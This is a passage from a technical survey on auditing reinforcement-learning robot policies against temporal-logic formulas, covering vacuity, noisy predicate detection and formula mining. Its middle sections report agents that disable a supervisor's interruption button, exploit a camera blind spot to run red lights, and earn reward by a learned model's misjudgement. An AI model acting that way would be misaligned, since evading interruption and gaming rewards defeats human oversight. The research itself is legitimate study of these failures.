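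Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applies this idea to trained policies. His main example is FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. He labelled one square "act" and another "reset", and used the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act ⇒ F reset).

If the agent visits "act", the last clause requires it to visit "reset" later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One goes through "act" and then "reset", while the other never visits "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, but only the first shows the agent resetting.

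Bacchiani distinguishes such paths by checking whether each would still satisfy the formula if resetting were impossible. He replaces "reset" with "false", which turns the last clause into "never act". The path that avoids "act" satisfies this stricter formula and the path through "act" violates it, so only the second path needed the reset to satisfy the original formula.

Conditional vacuity is 1 minus the share of successful runs in which the clause mattered. Suppose an agent satisfies the formula in 100 of 120 runs. It avoids "act" in 90 of those 100, and in the other 10 it acts and then resets. The conditional vacuity of the reset is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. The 20 failed runs don't count, and if every run fails, the measure is undefined. An agent that acted and reset in all 100 successful runs would have the same success rate but a vacuity of 0.

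A person who reads "if act, then eventually reset" will expect the robot to reset after acting. At a vacuity of 1, the robot never reaches the "act" square in a successful run, so those runs provide no evidence for that expectation. If someone bumps the robot onto the square, it may or may not reset. Bacchiani therefore recommends adding tests that force the triggering condition to occur. High vacuity isn't a fault in itself, though. For the clause "after a spill, wipe the table", the best robot would have a vacuity of 1 because it would never spill anything.

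The measure is less useful for plain goals and prohibitions. Replacing "goal" with "false" in "eventually reach the goal" leaves a formula that no run can satisfy, so the clause counts as having mattered in every successful run. The same happens with "never enter a hole", even if the robot never came near one. Bacchiani flags such clauses and treats their scores as sanity checks rather than evidence.

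### Whether the policy could have done otherwise

A vacuity of 0.9 may be caused by the policy or by the environment. If the "act" square were behind a wall, every policy would have a vacuity of 1. Bacchiani therefore calculates an environmental floor, the lowest vacuity that any policy could have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because a path through "act" and "reset" is as good as any other. An agent with a vacuity of 0.9 there has avoided the clause unnecessarily.

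He also compares each policy with others that perform about equally well, with satisfaction probabilities that differ by at most 0.02 and returns that differ by at most 5% of the range. The policy's excess vacuity is its own vacuity minus the average vacuity of these matched policies.

Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake policies on each of three rewards. The first was the environment's own reward, which does not depend on the formula. The second was given only when a run satisfied the formula. The third added potential-based shaping for progress toward satisfying it.

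| Reward | Mean excess vacuity of the reset | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying the formula | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Environment's own reward | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Satisfying the formula, with shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Policies rewarded only for satisfying the formula tended to avoid the reset clause, while those trained with shaping tended to use it. Yet Bacchiani proves that, for his form of shaping, the two rewards have exactly the same best policies. The difference must come from which of several equally good paths training tends to find, which nobody could predict by reading the formula. To rule out accidents of the set-up, he also ran the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with other training settings and with a second learning algorithm. However, he found this effect only in FrozenLake.

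### Six regimes

The audit starts from the formula in use, unlike methods that infer one after training, and examines what role each clause played. Bacchiani sorts these roles into six regimes.

| Regime | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Matched excess | Policies perform equally well but rely on the clause to different degrees, depending on the training reward. |
| Invariance | The environment fixes the role of the clause, whatever the training reward. |
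| Attenuation | The role of the clause varies between policies, but not systematically with the training reward. |
| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The policy with the highest return is not the one most likely to satisfy the formula. |
| Learnability or stability split | A satisfying policy exists, but some training rewards don't reliably lead to it. |
| Ablation hazard | The planned test of whether the clause influenced training is invalid. |

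FrozenLake is the case of matched excess, and a taxi simulation illustrates invariance. The taxi must pick up and drop off a passenger, and after a maintenance warning it must return to a set location. Under all three rewards, the trained taxis avoided the situation that triggers the warning, so their perfect record isn't evidence that they follow the maintenance rule. A water-tank controller is invariant in the opposite direction. After opening or closing, it must stay in the new mode for a minimum time. The tank's dynamics force the controller to switch, so both audited switching clauses had a vacuity of 0 in the policies trained on the formula.

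Attenuation appeared in an office task where the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order. All 300 policies satisfied the formula and earned the same return. About half of them never collected coffee first, and about half never collected mail first, but Bacchiani found no reliable link between this and the training reward.

A policy's probability of satisfying a formula should be compared with the highest probability the environment allows. One example comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. In this environment, the agent can press a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting it, and the formula requires the agent to reach the goal without pressing the button. Pressing it increases reward but violates the formula. Of 50 policies trained on the environment's own reward, 47 pressed the button and never satisfied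 the formula. All the policies trained on the formula left the button alone and satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the maximum for this environment.

In the other environment, the agent must reach its goal and avoid punishable behaviour even when its supervisor is absent. Without shaping, all 50 policies for each reward again reached a probability of 0.5, which was the best possible result with the interruption button but only half the maximum here. With shaping, all 50 reached the maximum of 1.

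Success rates differed most between training rewards in two larger grids, where the agent had to visit coloured squares in order while avoiding hazards. In the grid with bombs, none of the 28 runs trained on the environment's own reward produced a policy that satisfied the formula, even with up to a million episodes. All 28 runs rewarded only for satisfying the formula also failed, with up to two million episodes. With shaping, all 28 runs succeeded within 3,000 episodes. In the grid with a moving enemy, the same three methods succeeded in 0, 0 and 11 out of 11 runs. Someone who saw only the failed runs might wrongly conclude that the formula was impossible to satisfy.

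More training can also remove the difference, as it did in a world where drinking whisky makes the agent's later movements unreliable. Before the extra training, only 27 of 50 policies trained on the environment's own reward always satisfied the formula. Bacchiani counts this shortfall as instability, because the best policy under that reward was safe.

### Why deleting a clause and retraining can be an invalid test

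Vacuity describes what happened in the runs, but it doesn't show whether the clause influenced training. Retraining with the clause weakened or deleted and comparing the two policies may not show this either, because Bacchiani proves that the comparison can be meaningless.

His theorem applies to two formulas when every trajectory that satisfies the stronger one also satisfies the weaker one. If some policy satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1, that policy is optimal for both. This holds when reward is given only for satisfying the formula, because no policy can satisfy a formula with probability greater than 1. It also holds with his reward shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

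In FrozenLake, deleting the reset clause leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. The path through "act" and "reset" and the path that avoids "act" are both optimal before and after the deletion. If the training runs with and without the clause settle on different paths, the cause may therefore be chance rather than the missing clause. The theorem doesn't rule out clauses influencing training, and it doesn't apply where even the best policy sometimes fails.

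Weakening can also fail to isolate the part of the formula under study. In G(act ⇒ F reset), replacing either "reset" with "true" or "act" with "false" makes the clause trivially true. Both changes produce the same weakened formula, so retraining on it can't separate the influence of "act" from that of "reset". Bacchiani calls this a collision. His screening software also rejects changes that turn the whole formula into a constant and changes that make no difference in the given environment.

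To find out how common these problems are, he screened 173 published task specifications without training any policies. Of these, 149 came from DeepLTL, a 2025 method for following many LTL instructions, and 24 from the paper that introduced reward machines. Together they contain 4,526 occurrences of subformulas that a researcher might try to weaken.

| Result of the screening | Occurrences |
|---|---|
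| Flagged for a collision | 3,482 |
| Flagged because no run could succeed without the subformula | 1,297 |
| Passed the syntactic screen | 631 |

An occurrence can have more than one flag. Only about 14% of occurrences passed every check, and none did in the DeepLTL files. In Bacchiani's own test environments, the standard way of weakening a clause produced no valid experiments. These figures concern the retraining test and aren't evidence that 86% of the clauses had no effect on trained policies.

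A valid test needs two objectives where neither implies the other. Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake policies to reach the goal by way of "act" and 50 to reach it without touching "act". Both objectives were fully achievable and earned the same return in the environment, and every policy learned its own objective. He measured how differently the two groups moved about the grid using squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions. The distance was 0.618, above the threshold of 0.026 for differences that chance could explain (p = 0.0005).

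The two objectives required opposite behaviour, so a large difference is unsurprising. The experiment shows that the comparison can detect an influence, but not whether the reset clause influenced the policies in the original FrozenLake experiment.

### Auditing larger robots

All of these environments are small enough for software to calculate the best policy, the satisfaction probability and the floor exactly, which it cannot do for an arm with continuous joint angles and a neural-network policy. Bacchiani acknowledges this limitation and has not yet tried the audit on such a robot.

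Conditional vacuity would be the easiest part to transfer because it needs only recorded runs and the formula. If 10 of 100 successes include a reset, the estimated vacuity is 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.94. The floor is much harder to transfer because it depends on every policy the robot might have learned. Bacchiani suggests estimating it by sampling and constrained optimisation, which would turn exact regime labels into statistical ones. He expects the exact version to remain most useful for small safety-critical components, such as a protocol controller or a safety filter.

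### How detection errors reach the displayed stage

Bacchiani's audit assumes that the truth of each predicate is known, but a physical robot must infer it from cameras and other sensors. Because most automata have no transition back to an earlier stage, a single false "cup grasped" can leave the automaton in the wrong stage after the detector has corrected itself. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

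Even an accurate sensor can give many false signals when the event it detects is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* illustrates this in a grid world where a robot fetches coffee before going to the office. Two of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. The sensor fires on 99% of visits to those cells and 1% of visits to the others. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, it would fire on 198 of the 200 visits to a coffee machine and 106 of the 10,600 visits to other cells, so only 65% of its signals would be correct.

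After one such signal, the robot therefore has its coffee with probability about 0.65 and still needs to fetch it with probability about 0.35. A display that shows only the more likely stage would read "go to the office" and be wrong about one time in three. Showing both probabilities would let the observer see this uncertainty.

### Three ways of estimating the stage

Keeping probabilities doesn't by itself prevent errors from building up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three ways of estimating a reward machine's state. (Their first author, Andrew Li, did not work on the hot dog robots.)

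- With a single guess, the software decides whether each predicate is true and updates the stage as if the decision were certain.
- With independent updating, it keeps a probability for each stage and treats every detection as new, independent evidence.
- With a history-based estimate, a model predicts the stage directly from everything the robot has observed so far, and can learn that some detections repeat the same evidence.

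One example is a mining robot that must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. It can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite, so it has an estimated probability of gold for each square. One square contains pyrite but has an estimate of 0.6. If the software makes a single guess about that square, it rounds 0.6 up to "gold", and the stage changes to "go to the depot" after one dig there.

Independent updating overestimates the probability of having gold after repeated digs at the same square. If the estimate for a square is 0.3, the calculated probability is 0.3 after one dig, 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two, and 0.97 after ten. The real probability stays at 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the square contained gold. In this example, the history-based version avoids the error by counting only the first dig at each square.

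The researchers trained policies with each method and watched what they did.

| Environment | Single guess | Independent updating | History-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several different places |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
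| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders about outside | Goes in and does the chores |

In the traffic environment, a vehicle must collect a package and return home without running a red light. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses into the intersection. The light is red less than half the time, so the single guess about whether the vehicle ran a red light is always "no violation" in this case, and the policy learned to exploit this.

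In the kitchen environment, each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't tell from outside the kitchen whether it has been. Independent updating counts that chance again at every step, so after ten steps the estimated probability that a given chore has been done is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%. The robot then has no reason to go in, and an observer reading its estimates would conclude that the work was almost certainly finished.

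In both the kitchen task and a driving task, some policies succeeded despite poor estimates of the stage. In the kitchen, the single guess assumed that no chore was done. This was often false, but it sent the robot inside, where it could see which chores were done. In the driving task, a simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. All three methods produced successful policies, although only the history-based estimate was accurate on recorded runs of a random policy. Li and colleagues suggest that the trained cars compensated by driving closer to the pillar until there was no doubt.

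Li and colleagues therefore measured the accuracy of the estimates separately. For 100 recorded runs in each environment, they calculated how much probability each method assigned to the true stage. The history-based estimate was the most accurate in all four environments. If a report included this accuracy measure, readers could judge how far to trust the stage display, which they can't judge from the success rate. Calculating it requires knowing the true stage in a sample of runs.

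They also prove that independent updating can't always give the right answer, however good the detector. Suppose a hidden switch is on or off with equal probability and never changes, and the automaton moves to its second stage if the switch is on. The robot's first observation reveals nothing, so each stage has a probability of 0.5. The next observation shows that the switch is off. The probability of the second stage should now be 0, but independent updating keeps it at 0.5 or more because the automaton has no transition back. If the robot can observe the full state of its environment, all three methods can in principle be exact.

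The history-based estimate is specific to one automaton, so a new formula requires new training data with the correct stages marked. The estimate may also be poor for transitions that rarely occur in those data. It is harder to check by eye than a single guess because the stage comes from a neural network, whereas a person can trace the stage displayed by a single guess to a guard that the software evaluated as true.

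### Learning what the symbols refer to

In much of this research, programmers write the code that decides whether a predicate is true. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to recognise the predicates from examples. The robot then learned new tasks without any outside reward. It used the network to determine which predicates were true, moved through the reward machine accordingly and trained on the resulting rewards.

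The researchers used two simulated environments. The first was an 8 × 8 grid with red, green and blue circles and triangles, where they recorded 5,000 runs of random movement. The second was a robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes. They steered the gripper by hand for 350 runs and never handled more than one box per run.

On the grid, the robots learned all four test tasks almost perfectly. In one, they had to visit a red object, then a blue one, then a green one while avoiding triangles, and their average score was the maximum of 1.00, compared with −0.84 in the random recordings. The gripper learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording contained an example of this, so knowing the individual predicates was enough to judge new combinations of them. It did less well at finding the green box, opening its drawer if necessary, and lifting it, averaging 0.61 out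 of 1.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained another network on the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task directly, without predicates or a reward machine. In the drawer environment, policies trained on this network's output earned high rewards by its own estimate but almost none according to the correct labels. A report based on the robot's own judgement would have described these failures as successes. With learned predicates, the estimated and correct rewards rose together, and on the grid the robot's judgement was nearly perfect.

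The training examples for the predicates came from a hand-written program with access to the simulator, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with labels from people. The researchers warn that even with a precise formula, the robot could behave harmfully if the network assigns the wrong predicates to some states. An attacker might also manipulate what the robot sees so that it registers a step as complete when it isn't.

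### Labels from a vision-language model

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the hand-labelled examples with answers from the model Gemma-4-31B to questions about recorded images, such as "Is the drawer open?" These answers train a smaller network that labels what the robot sees. On the grid with circles and triangles, the resulting policies did as well as those trained with correct labels.

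A simulated tabletop with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube was much harder. In the table below, precision is the share of the model's "true" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of true cases for which the model answered "true".

| Predicate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube is in the drawer | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drawer is unlocked | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
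| Window is unlocked | 97.0% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Drawer is open | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Window is fully open | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

The model's overall accuracy was 85.7%, but it was less accurate at detecting whether the window was fully open than a detector that always output "no". That detector would have been right 63.9% of the time, because the window was fully open in 36.1% of the images. The smaller network made about as many mistakes with the window.

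Parac and colleagues reduce the damage from detector errors by improving on independent updating. Their software accounts for how often the detector is wrong about each predicate and for what is physically possible. For example, a locked drawer can't be open, so a false report of an open drawer doesn't advance the task while the drawer is locked. They compared this method with the two simpler ones and with perfect labels, averaging success rates over five training runs.

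| Task | Single guess | Independent updating | With error rates and physical constraints | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both and lock them | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

In three of the four tasks, the improved estimate fully made up for the faulty labels. The exception was closing and locking, the only task that required the robot to recognise that the drawer and the window were closed. Listing accuracy by predicate would have revealed this weakness in advance. It would also have shown observers that they could not rely on the detector's raw answers in the first task, where the robot opened the drawer and the window in 98% of runs but more than half of the detector's "window open" answers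 were wrong.

Small labelling error rates can also reduce success. On the grid, Parac and colleagues flipped 2% of the labels in a task that required visiting all six objects in a fixed order of colours. Success fell from 99% to 55% with a single guess, and from 98% to 79% with the improved estimate.

The method needs the detector's error rates, so someone still has to label a sample of runs correctly. Gemma was better at writing down the task than at recognising an open window. When it also wrote the predicates and reward machines from English task descriptions, 114 of 120 machines were equivalent to an expert's, and the other six were malformed.

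### Adding the tests to a success rate

Each of these tests would answer a question that we couldn't answer just by knowing that a robot satisfied its formula in 90 of 100 runs.

| Addition to the report | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional vacuity of each clause | Did the successes put this clause to the test? | The recorded predicates and the formula |
| Environmental floor | Could a successful robot have avoided the clause less often? | A model of the environment that is small enough to solve, or an approximation |
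| Highest possible satisfaction probability | Is 90% close to the best that any policy could do? | The same |
| A valid comparison of training objectives | Did this part of the specification influence what the robot learned? | Two objectives where neither implies the other, and many training runs |
| Precision and recall of each predicate | When the display reads "window open", is the window open? | Correct labels for a sample of observations |
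| Accuracy of the estimated stage | Is the robot at the step that the display shows? | The true stage in a sample of runs |

The order of these checks matters because detection errors also distort vacuity and the success rate. For example, suppose a robot reaches its goal safely in all 100 runs but goes through "act" in 20 of them and resets afterwards in only 10. It has 90 real successes, and the reset mattered in 10 of those, so the vacuity is 1 − 10/90, or 0.89. If the detector misses "act" in half of the 20 runs, five with a reset and five without, five violations are counted as successes. The measured success rate then rises from 90% to 95%, and the vacuity rises to 1 − 5/95, or 0.95. An engineer would therefore need to check the predicates against independent labels before calculating anything else from the robot's log.

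## Recovering a formula from a trained policy or from demonstrations

Many robots have no formula to audit because their designers trained them on a weighted sum of distances or had them copy a person. Anyone who wants a readable description has to find one afterwards. Searching for formulas that describe recorded behaviour is called specification mining, a term from software engineering, where programmers wanted to extract rules from recorded runs of a program.

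### Separating good runs from bad ones

The usual method needs two sets of trajectories, positive ones from the robot and negative ones from some other source. Software searches for a separating formula, which every positive trajectory satisfies and every negative one violates. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects trash from office wastebins. At each step it is in the hallway (h), the office (o), a wet area (w) or at the trash container (c).

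| Run | Label | Location at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | h h h h o h c h |
| 2 | Negative | h h h h c h o h h |
| 3 | Negative | h h h h h o w c h h h |
| 4 | Negative | h h h h h w o w c w w |

For the first two runs, one separating formula is F(o ∧ F X c), which requires a visit to the office and a later visit to the container. Runs 3 and 4 also satisfy it, so adding them to the negative set rules it out. The new formula is F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w, which also forbids the wet area. The robot's own run is the same in both cases, and the prohibition was added because the contrasting runs changed.

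A stranger formula, X X X X o, also separates all four runs. It means "the robot is in the office at its fifth step", which is true only of run 1. The standard problem is to find the shortest separating formula, and this one is shorter than the sensible one. More positive runs would probably rule out this coincidence, though others might remain. Raha and colleagues note that finding the shortest formula is NP-hard even for very small fragments of the logic, so their algorithm returns a separating formula that may not be the shortest.

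Leaving out the negative runs doesn't help, because nothing then excludes a catch-all formula such as "eventually in the hallway, the office or the wet area, or at the container", which every possible run satisfies.

### Comparing policies instead of trajectories

*On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas, 2023) uses the policy itself instead of contrasting data. The software can look up the policy's action probabilities in any state, including states the robot rarely visits. If a formula describes the policy's task well, a new policy trained on that formula should choose similar actions.

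Every candidate formula has the form F(task) ∧ G(constraint), which means "eventually satisfy the task and always satisfy the constraint". The user supplies the predicates, and each one appears once, with or without a "not", in either the task or the constraint. Within each part, "and" and "or" join the predicates in up to two groups.

The software stores each candidate formula as a string of zeros and ones. Three bits per predicate record whether it is negated, which part it belongs to, and which group within that part. Two more bits set how the groups combine, so a candidate with four predicates has 14 bits.

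To score a candidate, the software does the following:

1. It compiles the formula into an automaton and trains policies with a guard reward like that of Li and colleagues.
2. It trains up to three policies per formula and keeps one. According to the paper's text this is the policy with the most random actions, but according to its pseudocode it is the one closest to the target.
3. It discards the formula if the policy's average return is too low, which removes formulas that the robot can't satisfy.
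4. It samples states and compares the new policy's action probabilities with the target's.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge. The score is a weighted average over the sampled states:

D = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(new policy at sᵢ ‖ target policy at sᵢ), with

wᵢ = c(sᵢ) / Σⱼ c(sⱼ) and c(s) = 1 − H(s) / H_max.

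Here H(s) is the entropy of the target's action distribution in state s, a measure of how random its choice is, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. States where the target almost always takes the same action therefore count most, and states where it chooses completely at random don't count at all.

For example, suppose a robot can only turn left or right. It turns left with probability 0.9 at a junction and 0.6 on open floor. The weights are then 0.95 for the junction and 0.05 for the open floor.

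| | Left at the junction | Left on open floor | Unweighted average divergence | Weighted divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.9 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Candidate 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The two candidates look about equally good without weights, but the first is clearly better with them because it matches the target at the junction, where the target has a strong preference.

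This comparison also penalises overly general formulas. A robot that heads for A satisfies "eventually A, B or C", but a policy trained on that formula would often go to B or C, so its actions would differ from the robot's.

The search starts from a random candidate, scores every candidate that differs from it by one bit, and moves to the best of these neighbours if it scores better than the current candidate. If none does, the search flips the last two bits of each neighbour and scores the results. If that fails too, it explores around up to three of the best neighbours, even though they score worse than the current candidate. The search ends after ten moves or when these steps find nothing better.

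### What the searches found

Yuasa and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. The first was a grid-based game of capture-the-flag, in which they tried to explain the policy of a blue agent that had to reach the red flag while dealing with a red opponent. In the second, a car had to park without hitting a wall or another vehicle. In the third, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among hazards and a vase.

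| Target policy | Predicates | Candidates | Searches that found the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 4 | 640 | 2 of 10 |
| Parking | 3 | 96 | 3 of 8 |
| Navigation, trained on a formula | 3 | 96 | 6 of 8 |
| Navigation, trained on an ordinary reward | 3 | 96 | No true formula exists |

According to the paper's text, all eight searches for the first navigation policy found the true formula, but its results table shows that formula in only six. The figure of 640 may also be too low, because the definition of a candidate allows 96 different formulas for three predicates but 1,408 for four.

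In capture-the-flag, the true formula was "eventually the blue agent is at the red flag and the red agent is not at the blue flag, and always the blue agent is either away from the red agent or in its own territory". It had the lowest divergence, 8.0 × 10⁻⁸. The next lowest in the table, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, belonged to a formula that describes a different task, "eventually the blue agent is outside its own territory". A reader given this formula would not learn that the agent was trying to capture a flag.

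For the parking car, the next best formula was "eventually come close to the other vehicle, and never be at the goal and a wall at the same time". The researchers suggest that it captures the occasional runs that end in a collision. That may be so, but the formula would be badly wrong as a statement of the car's aim.

The method failed to find the true formula without the weights or without either of the two extra search steps, so all three seem to matter. However, the three policies trained on formulas were an easy test, because the candidate policies were trained with the same kind of reward as the target. In parking and navigation, the policy retrained on the true formula had a divergence of 0.00 from the target. Two independently trained networks would hardly ever match exactly, so the retraining may have repeated the target's own training run. The method would not have that advantage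 with a robot trained elsewhere.

### A policy that had no formula

The second navigation policy is closer to the situation in which someone would need this method. It had trained on a reward for approaching and reaching the goal and for avoiding hazards, and it reached the goal in about 60% of runs. There was no penalty for hitting the vase. The eight searches ended in three different formulas:

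| Formula | Divergence | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| F(goal ∨ ¬vase) ∧ G ¬hazard | 3.0501 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| F ¬goal ∧ G(¬hazard ∨ ¬vase) | 3.0504 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| F(goal ∨ hazard) ∧ G ¬vase | 3.0508 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |

Yuasa and colleagues consider the first formula reasonable, since the robot didn't always reach the goal and did learn to avoid hazards. But "eventually at the goal or not at the vase" is true at the first step of any run that starts away from the vase. That clause therefore adds nothing, and the formula means only that the robot never enters a hazard. It doesn't describe whether the robot reaches the goal, even though the reward was mainly about the goal.

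The other two formulas score almost as well as the best one. The second lets the robot enter a hazard as long as it isn't also at the vase, and the third counts reaching a hazard as completing the task. The best formula beats the second by about 0.01%, and the paper doesn't estimate how much the scores would vary if the policies were trained again. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which description is right.

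### The benefit and cost of repeated searches

A single search often gets stuck at a formula that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Running several searches and keeping the formula with the lowest divergence can recover the true formula without anyone knowing it in advance. This works if at least one search reaches the true formula and that formula scores best. If each capture-the-flag search has a 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent searches succeeds.

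Repetition can't help if the true formula doesn't score best. This can happen when a formula permits several good policies, as it did for Zheng and colleagues' drones, which had two possible routes. If the target policy took one route and the retrained policy took the other, the true formula would score poorly. Training several policies for each candidate formula reduces this risk if the software keeps the policy closest to the target.

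The search takes a lot of compute because every candidate formula requires reinforcement learning. In one capture-the-flag example, each search covered 42 to 73 of the 640 candidates (6.6% to 11.4%) and trained three policies per candidate, for a total of 126 to 219 training runs.

For parking, the eight searches scored 257 candidates in total, although only 96 exist. Unless the searches shared their results, scoring every candidate once would have taken less computation and could not have got stuck. Scoring every candidate soon becomes impractical as predicates are added, because the number of candidates grows exponentially.

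### Formulas with weights

Three years later, the same group published a much faster method in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026). Their neural network, TLNet, turns trajectories into a formula in about two to three minutes.

Weighted signal temporal logic (STL) gives each part of a formula a number for its importance. *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2021) describes a network in which each neuron stands for one part of such a formula, and parts with higher weights have more influence on the robustness of the whole. Training the network adjusts the weights.

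TLNet also uses the separating method, with 500 runs of the robot's policy as positive examples and 500 runs of random movement as negative ones. It first removes predicates that behave almost the same in both sets, then trains the weights to tell the sets apart, with a penalty for using the same predicate in several places. Finally, it repeatedly deletes the smallest weight and retrains.

In one version of capture-the-flag, where the red opponent went straight for the blue flag, six of ten training runs returned this formula:

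F(blue at red flag) ∧ G(0.30 blue at red flag ∨ 0.70 red not at blue flag).

When the opponent sometimes attacked the blue agent instead, the weights in the second part changed to 0.44 and 0.56. Yuasa and colleagues conclude that the first agent gave more priority to defending its flag and the second to capturing the opponent's. This is plausible, but they had no independent measure of how defensive each agent was.

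For a navigation robot pursued by another vehicle, seven of ten runs returned the expected formula, "eventually reach the goal, and never hit the chaser". For a robot arm that had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle, all ten runs recovered the goal but missed the rule about the obstacle. The researchers suspect that the gripper rarely touched the obstacle in the sampled trajectories. If random movement already obeys a rule, that rule can't distinguish the robot's behavior from random movement.

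They also tried negative runs in capture-the-flag, with the agent always taking its policy's least likely action, and the explanations were about as good. They didn't report this test for the pushing arm.

The weights also weaken "always" to "nearly always" in a TLNet formula, because TLNet replaces the minimum in the definition of robustness with a smoothed average. If "not touching the chaser" has a robustness of 0.5 at 99 steps and −0.5 at one step, the ordinary robustness of "never touch the chaser" is −0.5, a violation, but the smoothed value with the paper's settings is +0.43.

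### Scoring an explanation

To judge explanations by more than how well they separate the two sets of runs, Yuasa and colleagues propose three measures, each averaged over the task and the constraint:

- Conciseness is 1 divided by the number of predicates in the part.
- Consistency is the share of training runs that returned the most common version of the part, divided by the number of different versions.
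- Strictness is 1/(P − C + D), where P is the number of predicates available, counting negated ones separately, C is the number of "ands" and D the number of "ors".

The capture-the-flag formula above has one predicate in its task and two in its constraint, so its conciseness is (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75. The formula for the pushing arm has the same structure, and all ten runs returned it, but the paper reports a conciseness of 0.42. Adding 1 to each predicate count gives that figure. The comparison with other methods seems to count predicates the same way, and TLNet scored higher on conciseness than the three network-based alternatives in every scenario.

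These measures concern only the form of an explanation. A method that always returned the same short, wrong formula would score perfectly on conciseness and consistency. In two capture-the-flag scenarios, a method based on decision trees reached a consistency of 1.00, although the researchers describe its clauses as typically inaccurate. They leave user studies to future work.

### Learning formulas from demonstrations

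A formula can also be recovered from a person's demonstrations. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) searched for simple LTL formulas that explained the demonstrated behaviour. Araki and colleagues (2019) learned an automaton from demonstrations and showed that a person could change the robot's behaviour by editing the automaton's transitions. Chou and colleagues (2020) learned both the formula and the boundaries of the regions it referred to, assuming that the demonstrator acted close to optimally. *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines imitation learning with a search for an STL formula that describes the demonstrated task.

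Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, assume that the robot already has a reward for its task and needs to learn the constraint the demonstrator obeyed. Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning, alternates between two steps. First, a genetic algorithm, which improves formulas by repeatedly combining and altering them, searches for a truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) formula that all the demonstrations satisfy and that as many as possible of the robot's earlier runs violate. Then reinforcement learning trains a new policy to earn as much reward as it can under that formula, and the new policy's runs are added to the earlier runs for the next search.

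A robot that optimizes only for reward produces better contrasting data than random movement does. If the demonstrator took a long way round a red region, this robot will probably cut through it, and the difference between the two paths helps identify the missing rule.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with known constraints. For the table, they took one learned formula per task and measured how often runs that obeyed it violated the true constraint.

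| Task | True constraint | Demonstrations | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% |
| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg touching the hole once it is tilted, and the gripper's jaw until it is inserted | 100 | 11.2% |

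Apart from small differences in the distances, the first learned formula is (G avoid_red ∧ avoid_blue) U green, which differs from the true constraint only if the robot starts at green. Few people would recognise the second, ((F blue) U green) U red, as "red, then green, then blue". It also isn't quite equivalent, because a robot that starts in the red region satisfies it immediately, without visiting green or blue.

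A robot can also break the learned formula. When Cho and colleagues counted all runs in new environments, the peg-inserting policies violated the true constraint 63.3% of the time. They attribute this partly to counting even a one-step lapse as a violation, and partly to a training method that can let the policy break the constraint to gain more reward. The violations were small on average. Five comparison methods that learned numerical constraints or rewards did worse, with violation rates above 85.9% in new environments, except for one method in the wiping task.

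They also ran the peg task on a real Panda arm. The demonstrations used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees. After four hours of training for each new angle, the arm inserted pegs into holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. They present these results as qualitative and give no success rate.

### From a formula that fits to the robot's aim

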